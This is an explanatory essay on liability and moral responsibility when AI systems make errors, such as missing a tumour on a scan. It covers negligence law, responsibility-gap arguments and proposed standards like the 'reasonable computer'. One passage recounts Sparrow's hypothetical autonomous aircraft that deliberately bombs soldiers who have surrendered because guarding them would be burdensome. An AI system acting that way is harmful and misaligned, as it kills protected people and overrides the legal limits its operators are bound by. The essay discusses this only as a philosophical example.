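# Whether AI Systems Can Be Held to the Standards of Human Professionals When They Err

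## How professionals are held to account, and what differs when the error is a machine's

Most legal systems treat mistakes by doctors, lawyers and drivers in broadly the same way. A court compares what the person did with what a competent person in the same position would have done. If the conduct fell short, the person or their employer pays compensation. Professions also run their own checks to prevent further mistakes. Artificial intelligence systems now do some of the same work, such as reading medical scans, and they also make mistakes. Lawyers, philosophers, doctors and engineers disagree about whether these systems can be held to the standards that apply to human professionals.

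One hypothetical case illustrates most of the difficulty. A man with a persistent cough has a chest scan that shows a small tumour in the upper part of his left lung. In one version, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans) reports the scan as clear. In the other, the scan is read by a learned system (software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer). Its output is "clear", and the hospital relies on that to send him home. In both versions, a second scan a year later shows a much larger tumour, and someone who checks the original images sees at once that it was already there.

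### How a court judges the radiologist

If the patient sues the radiologist, he will sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. He has to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by reading his scan with less care than the standard demands, that the breach caused a worse outcome than he would otherwise have had, and that he suffered actual harm. Nobody will dispute the duty, since she was reading his scan. If the cancer had already spread so far that earlier treatment would have changed nothing, he loses on causation, however badly she read the scan.

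The parties usually argue most about breach. Courts judge skilled work by what competent members of the profession would do. The English test comes from a judge's direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have done something else. The House of Lords later added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* that the body of opinion must have a logical basis, so a hospital cannot win merely by finding experts who would have done the same.

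American courts call this kind of claim malpractice, and they traditionally judged it by the profession's customs. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes the old rule as a privilege unique to professionals, who set their own legal standard by what they customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics whose summaries of the law carry weight with courts, moved away from that rule. Its new wording, reproduced in *Malpractice* (Epocrates, 2025), defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" and lets juries override custom. Each state decides whether to adopt it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) warns doctors that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

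### Why a wrong result is not yet a fault

The Bolam test developed around choices of treatment, where good doctors can reasonably disagree. Some English judges have been uncomfortable applying it to scans. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, Lewis (2020) observed that a diagnosis from a scan is usually right or wrong, with no risks and benefits to weigh. He quoted Mr Justice Kerr, who had earlier applied the test to a missed skin cancer only "with some regret".

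Neither judge thought that a wrong reading proves negligence, however, and both had to follow the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). In that case screeners had reported four cervical smears from three women as negative, and all three women went on to develop invasive cancer. The court split the inquiry into three questions. Put in terms of the chest scan, they are:

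1. What does the scan show?
2. Could a radiologist exercising reasonable care fail to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent radiologist, aware of what a careful one would see, still treat the scan as clear?

The judge hears the experts and then decides, as a matter of fact, what the scan shows. Fault can lie only in failing to see what it shows or in deciding to call the scan clear.

The women won. The Department of Health had supported the health authority's appeal because it feared that the ruling would demand unattainable accuracy from the national screening programme (Dyer, 1999, *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal*). In the Southend case the patient lost. Two radiologists had reported on scans of a mass in her abdomen. The judge found that the mass was an infection and that their reports were wrong, but he found neither radiologist negligent, according to the Quarterly Medical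 Law Review (2020). The first radiologist had a proper basis for his opinion in what the scan showed. The second radiologist's report was "sub-optimal", but she had pointed to the need for further investigation and had discussed the scan with the surgeon.

The two sets of misreadings led to opposite results, which seems less odd given how often competent radiologists err. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a day-to-day error rate of 3 to 5%, and an average of about 30% in retrospective studies. It also describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the earlier reports. Their readings differed in a major way from colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%.

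Hindsight makes these errors look worse than they were. In a study of earlier mammograms from women later found to have breast cancer, reviewers who did not know the outcome found signs of the cancer in 41%, while reviewers who knew it found signs in 75%. Whoever pulled up the old chest images in our case also knew what to look for. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court as saying that a radiologist can follow every proper procedure and still fail to see something that is apparent in retrospect, and that such errors occur "in the absence of negligence".

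National standards for cervical screening from 1996 expected screeners to detect 85 to 95% of abnormal smears, and so to miss 5 to 15%. But a court cannot tell from such a target whether somebody read a particular slide with reasonable care, so the judge in *Penney* still had to decide what was on each slide and whether a competent screener could have passed it. The distinction between an acceptable error rate and an acceptable error matters a good deal for machines, because error rates are most of what anyone knows about them.

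Two other kinds of liability do not depend on the defendant's own carelessness. Strict liability for harm requires no proof that anyone was careless. The standard American example is the exploding soda bottle, where the manufacturer pays for the injury even if it took every precaution in its factory. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. If the radiologist read the scan negligently in the course of her job, the hospital that employs her has to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

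### What the profession does for itself

Few errors lead to a claim. According to the law firm CMS in *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging*, the English health service received 402 radiology claims in 2022/23, about 4% of its clinical claims. That is tiny compared with an error rate of several per cent of all scans, and catching mistakes is mostly left to the profession itself.

Professional accountability starts with a licence, which a doctor earns through examinations and supervised practice, and which the licensing body can take away. Juniors work under seniors, and the law recognises this arrangement. Quinn notes in *Adapting to the Future* that under *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* a doctor can discharge the duty of care by seeking help from a knowledgeable senior colleague. Laboratories use similar chains of review. In the screening programme that the Court of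 Appeal described, a screener who suspected an abnormality passed the slide to a checker, who passed it to a pathologist if it still looked abnormal. A slide that the screener thought normal was reported as negative. The chain therefore worked well for weeding out false alarms but did little to catch missed abnormalities, which were what harmed the three women.

Peer review, in which colleagues examine one another's work, is better placed to find misses. At one US Army medical centre, doctors reviewed 1,269 radiology errors at case conferences over eight years. In 42%, the radiologist had not reported a visible abnormality; in another 22%, the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. Outside checks can reveal wider problems. At the Kent and Canterbury Hospital, whose laboratory had read the smears in *Penney*, an independent check by another laboratory found enough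 errors to justify re-screening women across the area. In its own report, the hospital blamed the laboratory's failings on understaffing and weak management.

Discipline comes last, and it too concerns conduct more than results. *Department of Regulation & Licensing v. State Medical Examining Board* (Dykman, 1997) involved a radiologist who had failed to observe a fracture on a leg x-ray and an abnormality on another film. Wisconsin's medical board dismissed the disciplinary action against him, and a circuit court affirmed the dismissal. Dutch disciplinary courts have sometimes upheld such complaints. *Medical disciplinary jurisprudence in alleged malpractice in radiology* reports ten verdicts between 2010 and 2019 that upheld an allegation at least in part, several of them over missed findings such as an abscess or a small stroke.

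### What changes when the reader is a learned system

If the software misses the same tumour, the error comes from its training, since nobody at the developer wrote an instruction to ignore small tumours in the upper lung. Developers typically train such a system on a large number of scans with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal numerical settings until its outputs match the diagnoses well enough. Perhaps few of the training scans contained a tumour like this one. A claimant looking for a careless act has to examine how the developer chose the data and tested the result, or how the hospital decided to rely on the system, and may still find none. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that many of these tools look for patterns that people cannot recognise, so users often cannot tell an error from a success. He adds that no theory of negligence makes a person liable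 for harm that more care could not have prevented.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to prove what caused an error. Users cannot say why a system gave a particular output, and often its developers can't either. Many radiologists' errors are also hard to explain. By Brady's figures, 60 to 80% are perceptual, meaning that the doctor never noticed the abnormality, and questioning her will not reveal why. But she can at least say whether she missed a shadow or saw it and thought it harmless, which are different failures under the *Penney* questions. If a system's only output is "clear", a court cannot tell which of the two occurred.

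These systems are attractive partly because they are fast. The screeners in *Penney* averaged six to eight slides an hour, while software can process images far faster and around the clock. Carefully checking every output would remove much of that speed advantage, but a person who checks less carefully risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it.

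When a radiologist misses a tumour, a colleague might well have caught it, and she might have caught it herself on another day. Identical copies of a learned system, given the same image, will generally make the same mistake in every hospital that runs them. Selbst calls errors of this sort "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". Applying a 4% error rate to a billion examinations a year gives about 40 million human errors, but those are spread across a whole profession, while a flaw in a widely used system repeatedly affects patients with the same kind of tumour. But one repair can also reach every copy of the system, whereas a case conference teaches only the people in the room. Buying a second system as a cross-check may help less than one would hope if the two tend to fail on the same cases.

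A learned system also has no licence, income or reputation to lose, so penalties cannot deter it as they can a professional. More than 52% of respondents to a Society of Breast Imaging survey, which *Radiologist burnout* cites, reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and that fear presumably makes some of them more careful. Penalties can still give the companies and people around a system a reason to test it harder, but only if somebody has first decided which of them should pay.

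Several parties may share responsibility for a machine's error. One company may have supplied the training data, another trained the system, and a third built it into the scanner. The hospital bought it, and a radiologist may have signed the report. Responsibility can also be divided in human medicine, as the Kent laboratory shows, but in that case a court could start with a person who had looked at the slide.

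Vicarious liability does not cover an AI system's errors, at least in England. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, published a non-binding statement of the law, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the statement excludes vicarious liability because one person can be vicariously liable only for another person's wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. Quinn suggests treating the system as an agent, so that liability would pass to whoever controls it, but that would change the law.

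The hospital remains vicariously liable if its radiologist uses the system negligently. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026), in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, describes a harder situation, in which the clinician used the tool reasonably but the tool was wrong. The defendant will then argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to claim against the developer or supplier.

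### Three questions and four views

The machine version of the case contains three separate questions, and an answer to one leaves the others open.

When an AI system misses something on a scan, the part of the *Penney* test that establishes what the scan shows applies unchanged. The rest of the test, which determines whether the miss was a fault, requires a "reasonably competent" party for comparison. That party might be a human radiologist, another system of the same kind, or the people who built and bought this one.

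Radiologists have been divided over who should take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* also cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

What routine do people use to catch and correct the error? Staff can discuss the system's miss at a case conference, but the discussion won't improve the system unless somebody changes it.

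Writers on these questions hold four main views. Some philosophers think there may be a responsibility gap, where blame seems due for a harm but no person can fairly be blamed. Others would judge the system's output as they would a competent human's, so that missing a tumour is a fault if a competent radiologist would have caught it. A third group would hold the developer responsible. The UK taskforce partly supports this view, since according to the law firm Pinsent Masons it considers a developer's liability more likely the more a system can do without human input. A fourth group would hold the deployer responsible, meaning the organisation or professional that uses the system on real cases. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts already hold the professional responsible when the system suggests a diagnosis and a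 radiologist confirms or rejects it.

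## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

If software misses a tumour, some philosophers would say that nobody may be at fault. The classic argument for this view, from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), is largely about how programmers lose control of what they make.

### Matthias's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
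2. If a machine keeps learning while it works, neither its maker nor its user can control or foresee what it will do.
3. So when such a machine causes harm, it is unfair to blame either of them.

Most philosophers accept something like step 1, and it fits how people treat ordinary machines. The owner learns from the manual what a machine will do, and from then on controls it and is responsible for it. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

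The argument depends mainly on step 2. The author of a conventional program wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developer has to test it to find out what it does. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after they are sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The manufacturer did not choose this behaviour and could not have predicted it. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lift learns by making them.

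Matthias doesn't think human supervision solves the problem, because it is often impossible. The machine may work too fast, have information that the supervisor lacks, or be in use because no expert was available. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must either blame people unfairly or blame no one.

One of Matthias's examples resembles the chest scan. A system learns to recognise cancer cells in lung biopsies, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers accepted more false alarms so that it would hardly ever miss a cancer. A false alarm can harm a healthy person, but he does not blame the programmer, who had done the best he could with a machine whose limits everyone knew.

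This argument differs from the one about the lift. The programmer foresaw the false alarms, so if he is blameless, it is because his choice was reasonable. This seems the better argument, and it is the one that applies to a scan reader whose developer locks its settings before sale, since that system does not keep learning at the hospital.

Matthias rejects the idea that statistics could supply the missing foresight, arguing in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. But blame does not require a guarantee. People blame a drunk driver because he knew the risk, even though he could not know whether he would hit anyone. Matthias also concedes, in another footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, which weakens much of his case that nobody can fairly be blamed.

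### Weapons, and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not through a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow looks for someone to charge and rejects each candidate. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes his conclusion that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers can properly answer for it, that holding the officer who sent it responsible sometimes means holding him entirely responsible for actions he did not control, and that nobody can punish a machine.

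Sparrow then argues that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, because the least we owe an enemy is that someone takes responsibility for killing him. He concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Schulzke disagrees in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

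The premise about war does not easily apply to hospitals, because it concerns decisions to kill, and nobody in the scan case decided to harm the patient. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which no one can justly be held responsible. He objects to weapons that routinely cause such deaths.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates two questions that Matthias conflated: who pays for a harm and who deserves punishment for it. He thinks the law can find someone to pay, through strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund, but that finding someone to punish is harder. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and based the punishment more on what the offender deserved than on what would deter others. But on the usual theories, a person deserves punishment only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence.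 A robot has none of these, and its makers will often have none either. People then want to punish someone but have no fitting target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

In the scan case this gap looks small. By Danaher's own test, ordinary carelessness does not deserve retribution, so a human radiologist who overlooked the tumour would not deserve it either. The patient may be just as angry whether a person or software missed it. The danger is that he directs his anger at whoever is nearest, such as a clinician who signed off the software's report. Critics call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) instead tries to debunk the retributive intuitions themselves. If that succeeds, an unpunished harm may be no moral loss, but people will presumably keep looking for culprits.

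### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

A culpability gap arises when people's actions lead to harm but each person has a good excuse. In the scan case, the developer tested the system, the hospital followed the instructions, and neither could have known that the system would fail on this patient.

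The moral accountability gap concerns explanation. People owe one another reasons for what they do, even when nobody is accused of anything. If the patient asks his doctor why she sent him home, she can tell him that the software's output was "clear", but she cannot explain why the software gave that output.

Public bodies also owe the public explanations, and the public accountability gap opens when they cannot give them. Suppose the hospital belongs to a national health service. Its own doctors used to decide how suspicious a shadow must be before it is flagged, but now that decision may be made by engineers at a private company who do not answer to any parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not disclose why their software had failed.

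The active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. People who work with AI have a professional duty to prevent harm, but they may not realise it, or may lack the training or the nerve to act on it. An engineer might assume that small tumours are the hospital's problem. A hospital manager might know that the system needs a local trial but skip it because the waiting list is long.

Matthias's critics mostly argue about culpability, so even if they are right, the other three gaps may remain. None of the four requires a machine that learns while in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced them long before AI.

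### Many hands

In 1980, Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in bureaucracies, where so many people contribute to a decision that no one of them seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1994. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) quotes her observation that anyone who looks for the person who should answer for harm caused by a computer finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions".

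Blame shared among several parties is a different problem from Matthias's, although the two often occur together. Suppose the data supplier left out most small tumours, the developer noticed a poor test result and released the system anyway, and the hospital skipped its trial. Each was somewhat careless, and each can blame the others. An investigator with access to everyone's emails could divide up the blame. There would be a gap in Matthias's sense if the investigator instead found that everyone had taken reasonable care.

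An error that nobody can fairly be blamed for looks the same from outside as one caused by carelessness, and a careless company has an incentive to claim that nobody was at fault. Goetze worries that computing professionals can use this confusion to accept praise for their systems while deflecting blame. Matthias himself told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. He seems to be complaining more that powerful companies avoid blame than that nobody deserves it.

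### Is it enough to foresee the kind of failure?

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, rejects Matthias's second step. He argues that people make deliberate choices at five layers of any learned system, and that responsibility can follow those choices. For the chest scan they might look like this:

| Layer | What people choose | In the scan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective | How heavily training penalises a missed tumour compared with a false alarm |
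| 1 | Training | Which scans the system learns from |
| 2 | Deployment | Whether a "clear" output is enough to send a patient home |
| 3 | Use | Which images and details staff enter |
| 4 | Care afterwards | Whether anyone tracks the misses and acts on them |

Nobody at any layer chose to miss this tumour. Hilbert thinks people can still be liable, because liability requires only that their choices made this category of harm a foreseeable risk. He compares a learned system to a die. The manufacturer chooses the number of sides but not how the die lands, and it knows that the same number will occasionally come up five times in a row. If such a run would do damage, the manufacturer is responsible for the design and for the warning on the box. People bear more responsibility the more specifically they intended the result, but those who only should have known the risk still bear some.

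The dispute is about how specifically to describe the harm. Matthias means this error by this machine, which nobody could foresee, while Hilbert means missed small tumours in general, which any competent developer would expect. Danaher, following the legal scholar Ryan Calo, partly sides with Matthias, doubting that the ordinary test of reasonable foreseeability can cover behaviour that no manufacturer anticipated. For a scan reader, Hilbert's description seems right, because the developer sells a system for finding tumours, and missing some is the most obvious way for it to fail.

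Hilbert allows one exception, a system that rewrites its own objectives until none of them come from a human choice, and he thinks no such system exists. He also admits that, in practice, lawyers may struggle to divide responsibility among several companies or to prove fault inside an opaque model, that some harms appear only after deployment, and that courts are slow.

Hilbert does not fully deal with the difference between foreseeing a kind of harm and being at fault for it. Every radiologist can foresee that she will miss some tumours this year, and nobody blames her for practising. If the developer tested its system on small tumours, published the miss rate and had no better design available, and the system misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, releasing it may have been the careful thing to do. Hilbert's own grading allows for this, because he would ask whether a reasonable alternative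 design existed and whether the warnings were adequate. If the developer passes those tests and everyone else was careful too, there is still a reason to compensate the patient but no one to blame, so Hilbert's argument makes Matthias's gap much smaller but does not quite close it.

### Does the gap matter?

Other critics accept that some harms will be nobody's fault but deny that this is a serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, put the philosopher Peter Königs in this group because, they say, he thinks existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. They describe Daniel Tigard's proposal as corrective responsibility, which concerns what people should do next and so depends less on finding someone to blame.

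Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a fuller version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that the technology reduces risk overall, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails no more often than is technically unavoidable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to show. Engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but people still disagree about what they are for learned systems.

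Simpson and Müller's argument is strong for medical scans. Blameless misses are already routine, as the Southend case showed. But the patient there lost her claim because nobody was to blame. If software takes over the reading and a larger share of the remaining misses are blameless, a larger share of injured patients will get no compensation, even if fewer patients are injured.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

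Goetze agrees with Matthias that often no human is blameworthy, but still thinks that developers owe the patient something. The argument starts with a child at a family dinner who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

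Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency stops and another's behaviour begins. Parents shaped the child who poured the gravy, and developers similarly shaped the system by choosing its data, setting its goal and deciding when to stop training it. When the system does harm, the developers should do much of what a guilty person would have to do. For the missed tumour, that could mean explaining the failure to the patient, apologising, offering compensation and changing the system so that it stops missing similar tumours.

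Goetze's theory is attractive because it does not depend on first proving fault, which could take years. But Goetze ties the strength of the duty to how central the connection is to a person's identity, so that parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. A developer who regards her job as just a job would then seem to owe the patient less than a dedicated colleague would, which can't be right. A duty that came with the role would avoid this problem, and Goetze does also appeal to the professional's role. Goetze also complains that professional codes in computing lack effective enforcement, but a moral duty is no easier to enforce.

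### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove mathematically that, past a certain point, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They propose four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent can have a share only if its actions had some causal effect on the outcome.
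- Foreseeability bound: an agent's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent must have more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where people and AI agents form a feedback loop. A radiologist and her software form one if the software sets the order in which she sees scans and her reports change how it ranks the next batch. A system that reads a scan once and outputs "clear" is not part of such a loop.

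The proof also defines the software's autonomy as the proportion of its behaviour that falls outside human approval, multiplied by the proportion of its beliefs that its supervisor cannot predict from her own. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the autonomy is 0.72. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that for certain outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy, here 0.28. By the foreseeability bound, neither the radiologist nor the software can have a share of responsibility above 0.28, so together they can have at most 0.56. Under attributability nobody else can have a share, and under completeness the shares must add up to 1, so the remaining 0.44 cannot be assigned to anyone. In general, with n members in the smallest loop and autonomy A, the shares can reach 1 only if n × (1 − A) is at least 1, so A can be no higher than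 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two members.

The proof does not use non-vacuity, so a critic has to reject one of the other three axioms or deny that the model fits. The foreseeability bound is the weakest. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting a child, and hits one. Read literally, the axiom limits his responsibility to 1%, so completeness fails even in an ordinary road accident that involves no AI. According to Hilbert, courts instead look at how far a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm, and then divide responsibility by a rule rather than treating the probabilities as shares.

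Simpson and Müller would give up completeness, since they accept that some harms are partly or wholly nobody's responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga answer that lowering the required total only moves the limit. That is true, but the limit can move a long way. If assigning half the responsibility is enough, the limit for a loop of two rises to 0.75, and the example above passes.

Hilbert could keep attributability and dispute how the outcome is described. The proof relies on outcomes affected only by those inside the loop, which leaves out the developer who trained the software. The model also allows some of the responsibility to fall on the software, which can neither pay nor apologise, so the patient may not get full redress even when all of the responsibility has been assigned.

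Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 simulated groups, which checks the mathematics but cannot show how autonomous the software in any real hospital is. They point to joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several defendants pay for the whole harm. A defendant's share under that rule need not depend on what they could have predicted. The theorem is a good reason to tie responsibility less tightly to foresight, but it gives little support to the conclusion that nobody can be held responsible.

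### What compensation can close

Matthias's argument still applies to a smaller class of cases, in which the failure was of a foreseeable kind and everyone involved took reasonable care. Compensation deals with part of the culpability gap in those cases, because one purpose of blame was to get the patient paid, and strict liability or an insurance fund can do that without finding anyone at fault. The patient still has no one to condemn, but if everyone was careful, no one deserves condemnation.

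A scheme that pays without asking about fault does much less for moral accountability. A patient who is paid still does not learn why the system failed to flag his tumour, and the scheme may remove the occasion for finding out. Hilbert offers the American vaccine injury fund as a possible model for AI. Roughly 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements are quick and humane, but they do not explain what happened. For the same reason, the public accountability gap stays open unless the law separately requires hospitals and their suppliers to disclose how the software works and how often it fails.

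Requiring developers to pay compensation only partly secures active responsibility. A developer that must pay for every missed tumour has a reason to check before release whether its system misses small ones. A developer that pays a flat contribution into a common fund has much less reason to check. Even with the right financial incentives, engineers still need to learn which failures to look for, and hospital managers still need help to insist on a trial while the waiting list grows.

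## The view that the system should be judged as a competent human would be

Even if nobody deserves blame for a missed tumour, someone still has to decide whether the scan was read well enough. Some lawyers would judge the reading itself before considering the people behind it. In their view, if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, reporting the scan as clear was negligent even if software did it, and some person or company has to pay.

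### The case for one standard

The patient had the same cancer and lost the same year of treatment in both versions of the case. It seems arbitrary to make his claim depend on whether a doctor or a program read the scan.

A single standard would also be practical. Courts already ask expert radiologists what a careful colleague would have seen, and the experts can answer without knowing how the software works. It is harder for a patient to prove that the developer was careless, partly because the developer holds most of the documents.

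Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that the safer option can cost more under American law, because people who injure others usually pay only if they were negligent, while the supplier of a machine that does the same damage is probably strictly liable. As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 people with lung cancer, radiologists miss 40 tumours, 10 of them through negligence. Software misses only 20, of which a competent radiologist would have caught 8. The radiologists would pay for 10 misses and the software's supplier for all 20, but the supplier would pay for only 8 if the software were judged as a competent radiologist would be.

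| Reader and rule | Missed tumours | Patients who get compensation | Patients who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, negligence | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Software, strict liability | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Software, Abbott's rule | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Under strict liability, switching to the software halves the number of missed tumours but doubles the number of patients owed compensation. Abbott thinks this discourages people from adopting machines that would prevent accidents.

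He proposes that if the supplier shows its system is safer than a reasonable person, the court should judge the system's act in negligence, as it would a person's, instead of treating the case as one about a defective product. The supplier would still pay if the act was negligent. The rule would cover only machines that work out for themselves how to do a task, as a self-driving car does when a passenger gives it a destination.

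Error rates can help a supplier through the first step, but the second concerns a single act. A system that misses half as many tumours as radiologists do may still miss some that any radiologist would see, and Abbott's rule sensibly makes the supplier pay for those. The other 12 patients in the last row would get no compensation under this rule, though they would under strict liability. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much strict liability hinders the adoption of safe machines. Companies have since put driverless taxis on the streets of several American cities without the change Abbott wanted, so strict liability can't be a decisive obstacle there.

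### Judging people against machines

Abbott would also judge people by what a machine would have done, once machines are safer than people and it is practical to use them instead. A radiologist who missed a tumour that the software would have caught would be liable even if she had done her best. She could go on reading scans without the software, but at her own risk. Later, courts would compare machines with other machines. Abbott expects machines to cause so little harm by then that the machine standard would mainly make people almost strictly liable for the accidents they cause.

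Under a milder rule, a court would ask whether a reasonable radiologist would have used the software. Abbott considers this rule and prefers to compare the radiologist directly with the software. But people and software tend to miss different things. A court that compared them scan by scan would find the radiologist negligent whenever the software would have done better, and would give her no credit for the tumours she catches and the software misses. The milder rule avoids this because the court would judge her decision about whether to use the software, which she could have made differently.

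### The reasonable algorithm and the machine employee

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar, defended a similar standard in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018). She found it anomalous that a doctor and a program can make the same wrong diagnosis and fall under different branches of the law. She also concluded that judging an algorithm adds something to judging its programmer. The chest scan shows why it might, since a developer can choose its data and tests carefully and still produce a system that misses a tumour any competent radiologist would see.

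*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021) proposes a standard that allows for the differences between human and machine decisions. For a system that reads medical scans, that might mean making no allowance for tiredness at the end of a night shift, since software does not get tired. It might also mean asking whether the system had access to the patient's earlier scans, which a radiologist would have looked up.

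Neither proposal requires the software to pay, so each needs a rule about who does. Anat Lior suggested one in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She compares the system to an employee, so the person or organisation it works for would be vicariously liable for its wrongs, as an employer is. A court or legislature in England would have to change the law to adopt this rule.

The analogy also doesn't by itself establish who the employer is. A hospital chooses its radiologist, gives her work, corrects her and can dismiss her. With an AI system, the hospital decides which scans it reads, but the developer trained it and usually controls any changes to it, so each has some claim to be the employer.

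### Does a machine have any conduct to judge?

Critics object that algorithms are not persons. Negligence means failing to take care, they argue, and software cannot take care because it has no attention that could lapse and makes no choices it could regret.

The usual reply is that the law's standard is external, meaning that a court looks at what the defendant did and mostly ignores the defendant's state of mind. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver who had injured her instructor to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she was doing her best and could not yet drive that well. Abbott appeals to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought a man born "hasty and awkward" should still be liable for his accidents, because they hurt his neighbours just as much as careless ones would.

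The reply works for compensation, but the standard is not completely external. A driver who has a sudden, unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian is not negligent, because he was no longer really driving. The law still requires an agent who could have acted otherwise, and it is doubtful that software is one. Abbott and Lior don't need it to be, because they use the comparison with a competent person only to decide when a company owes money, much as a court might use a building code to decide whether a staircase was safe. Showing that the software deserves punishment would take a further argument.

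### Britain's careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have applied this idea most fully to self-driving vehicles. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can drive itself in public without a human monitoring it, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out a draft statement for consultation in June 2026.

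The careful and competent driver, like the competent radiologist, is a model of good conduct, and is better than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people who can drive well but don't always bother. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

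The department could have chosen something else. In its work leading up to the Act, the Law Commission, an official law reform body, had put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Opinion was divided, and the Commission left the choice to ministers. When the department called for evidence in 2025, some respondents thought "careful and competent" was unambitious for machines that do not get tired, and expected the public to want more. The department kept the standard anyway. Nobody had defined a higher one in measurable terms, and many of the behaviours respondents listed for a higher standard were also on their lists for "careful and competent". A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard,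 so extra British requirements could delay the vehicles and any safety gains they bring.

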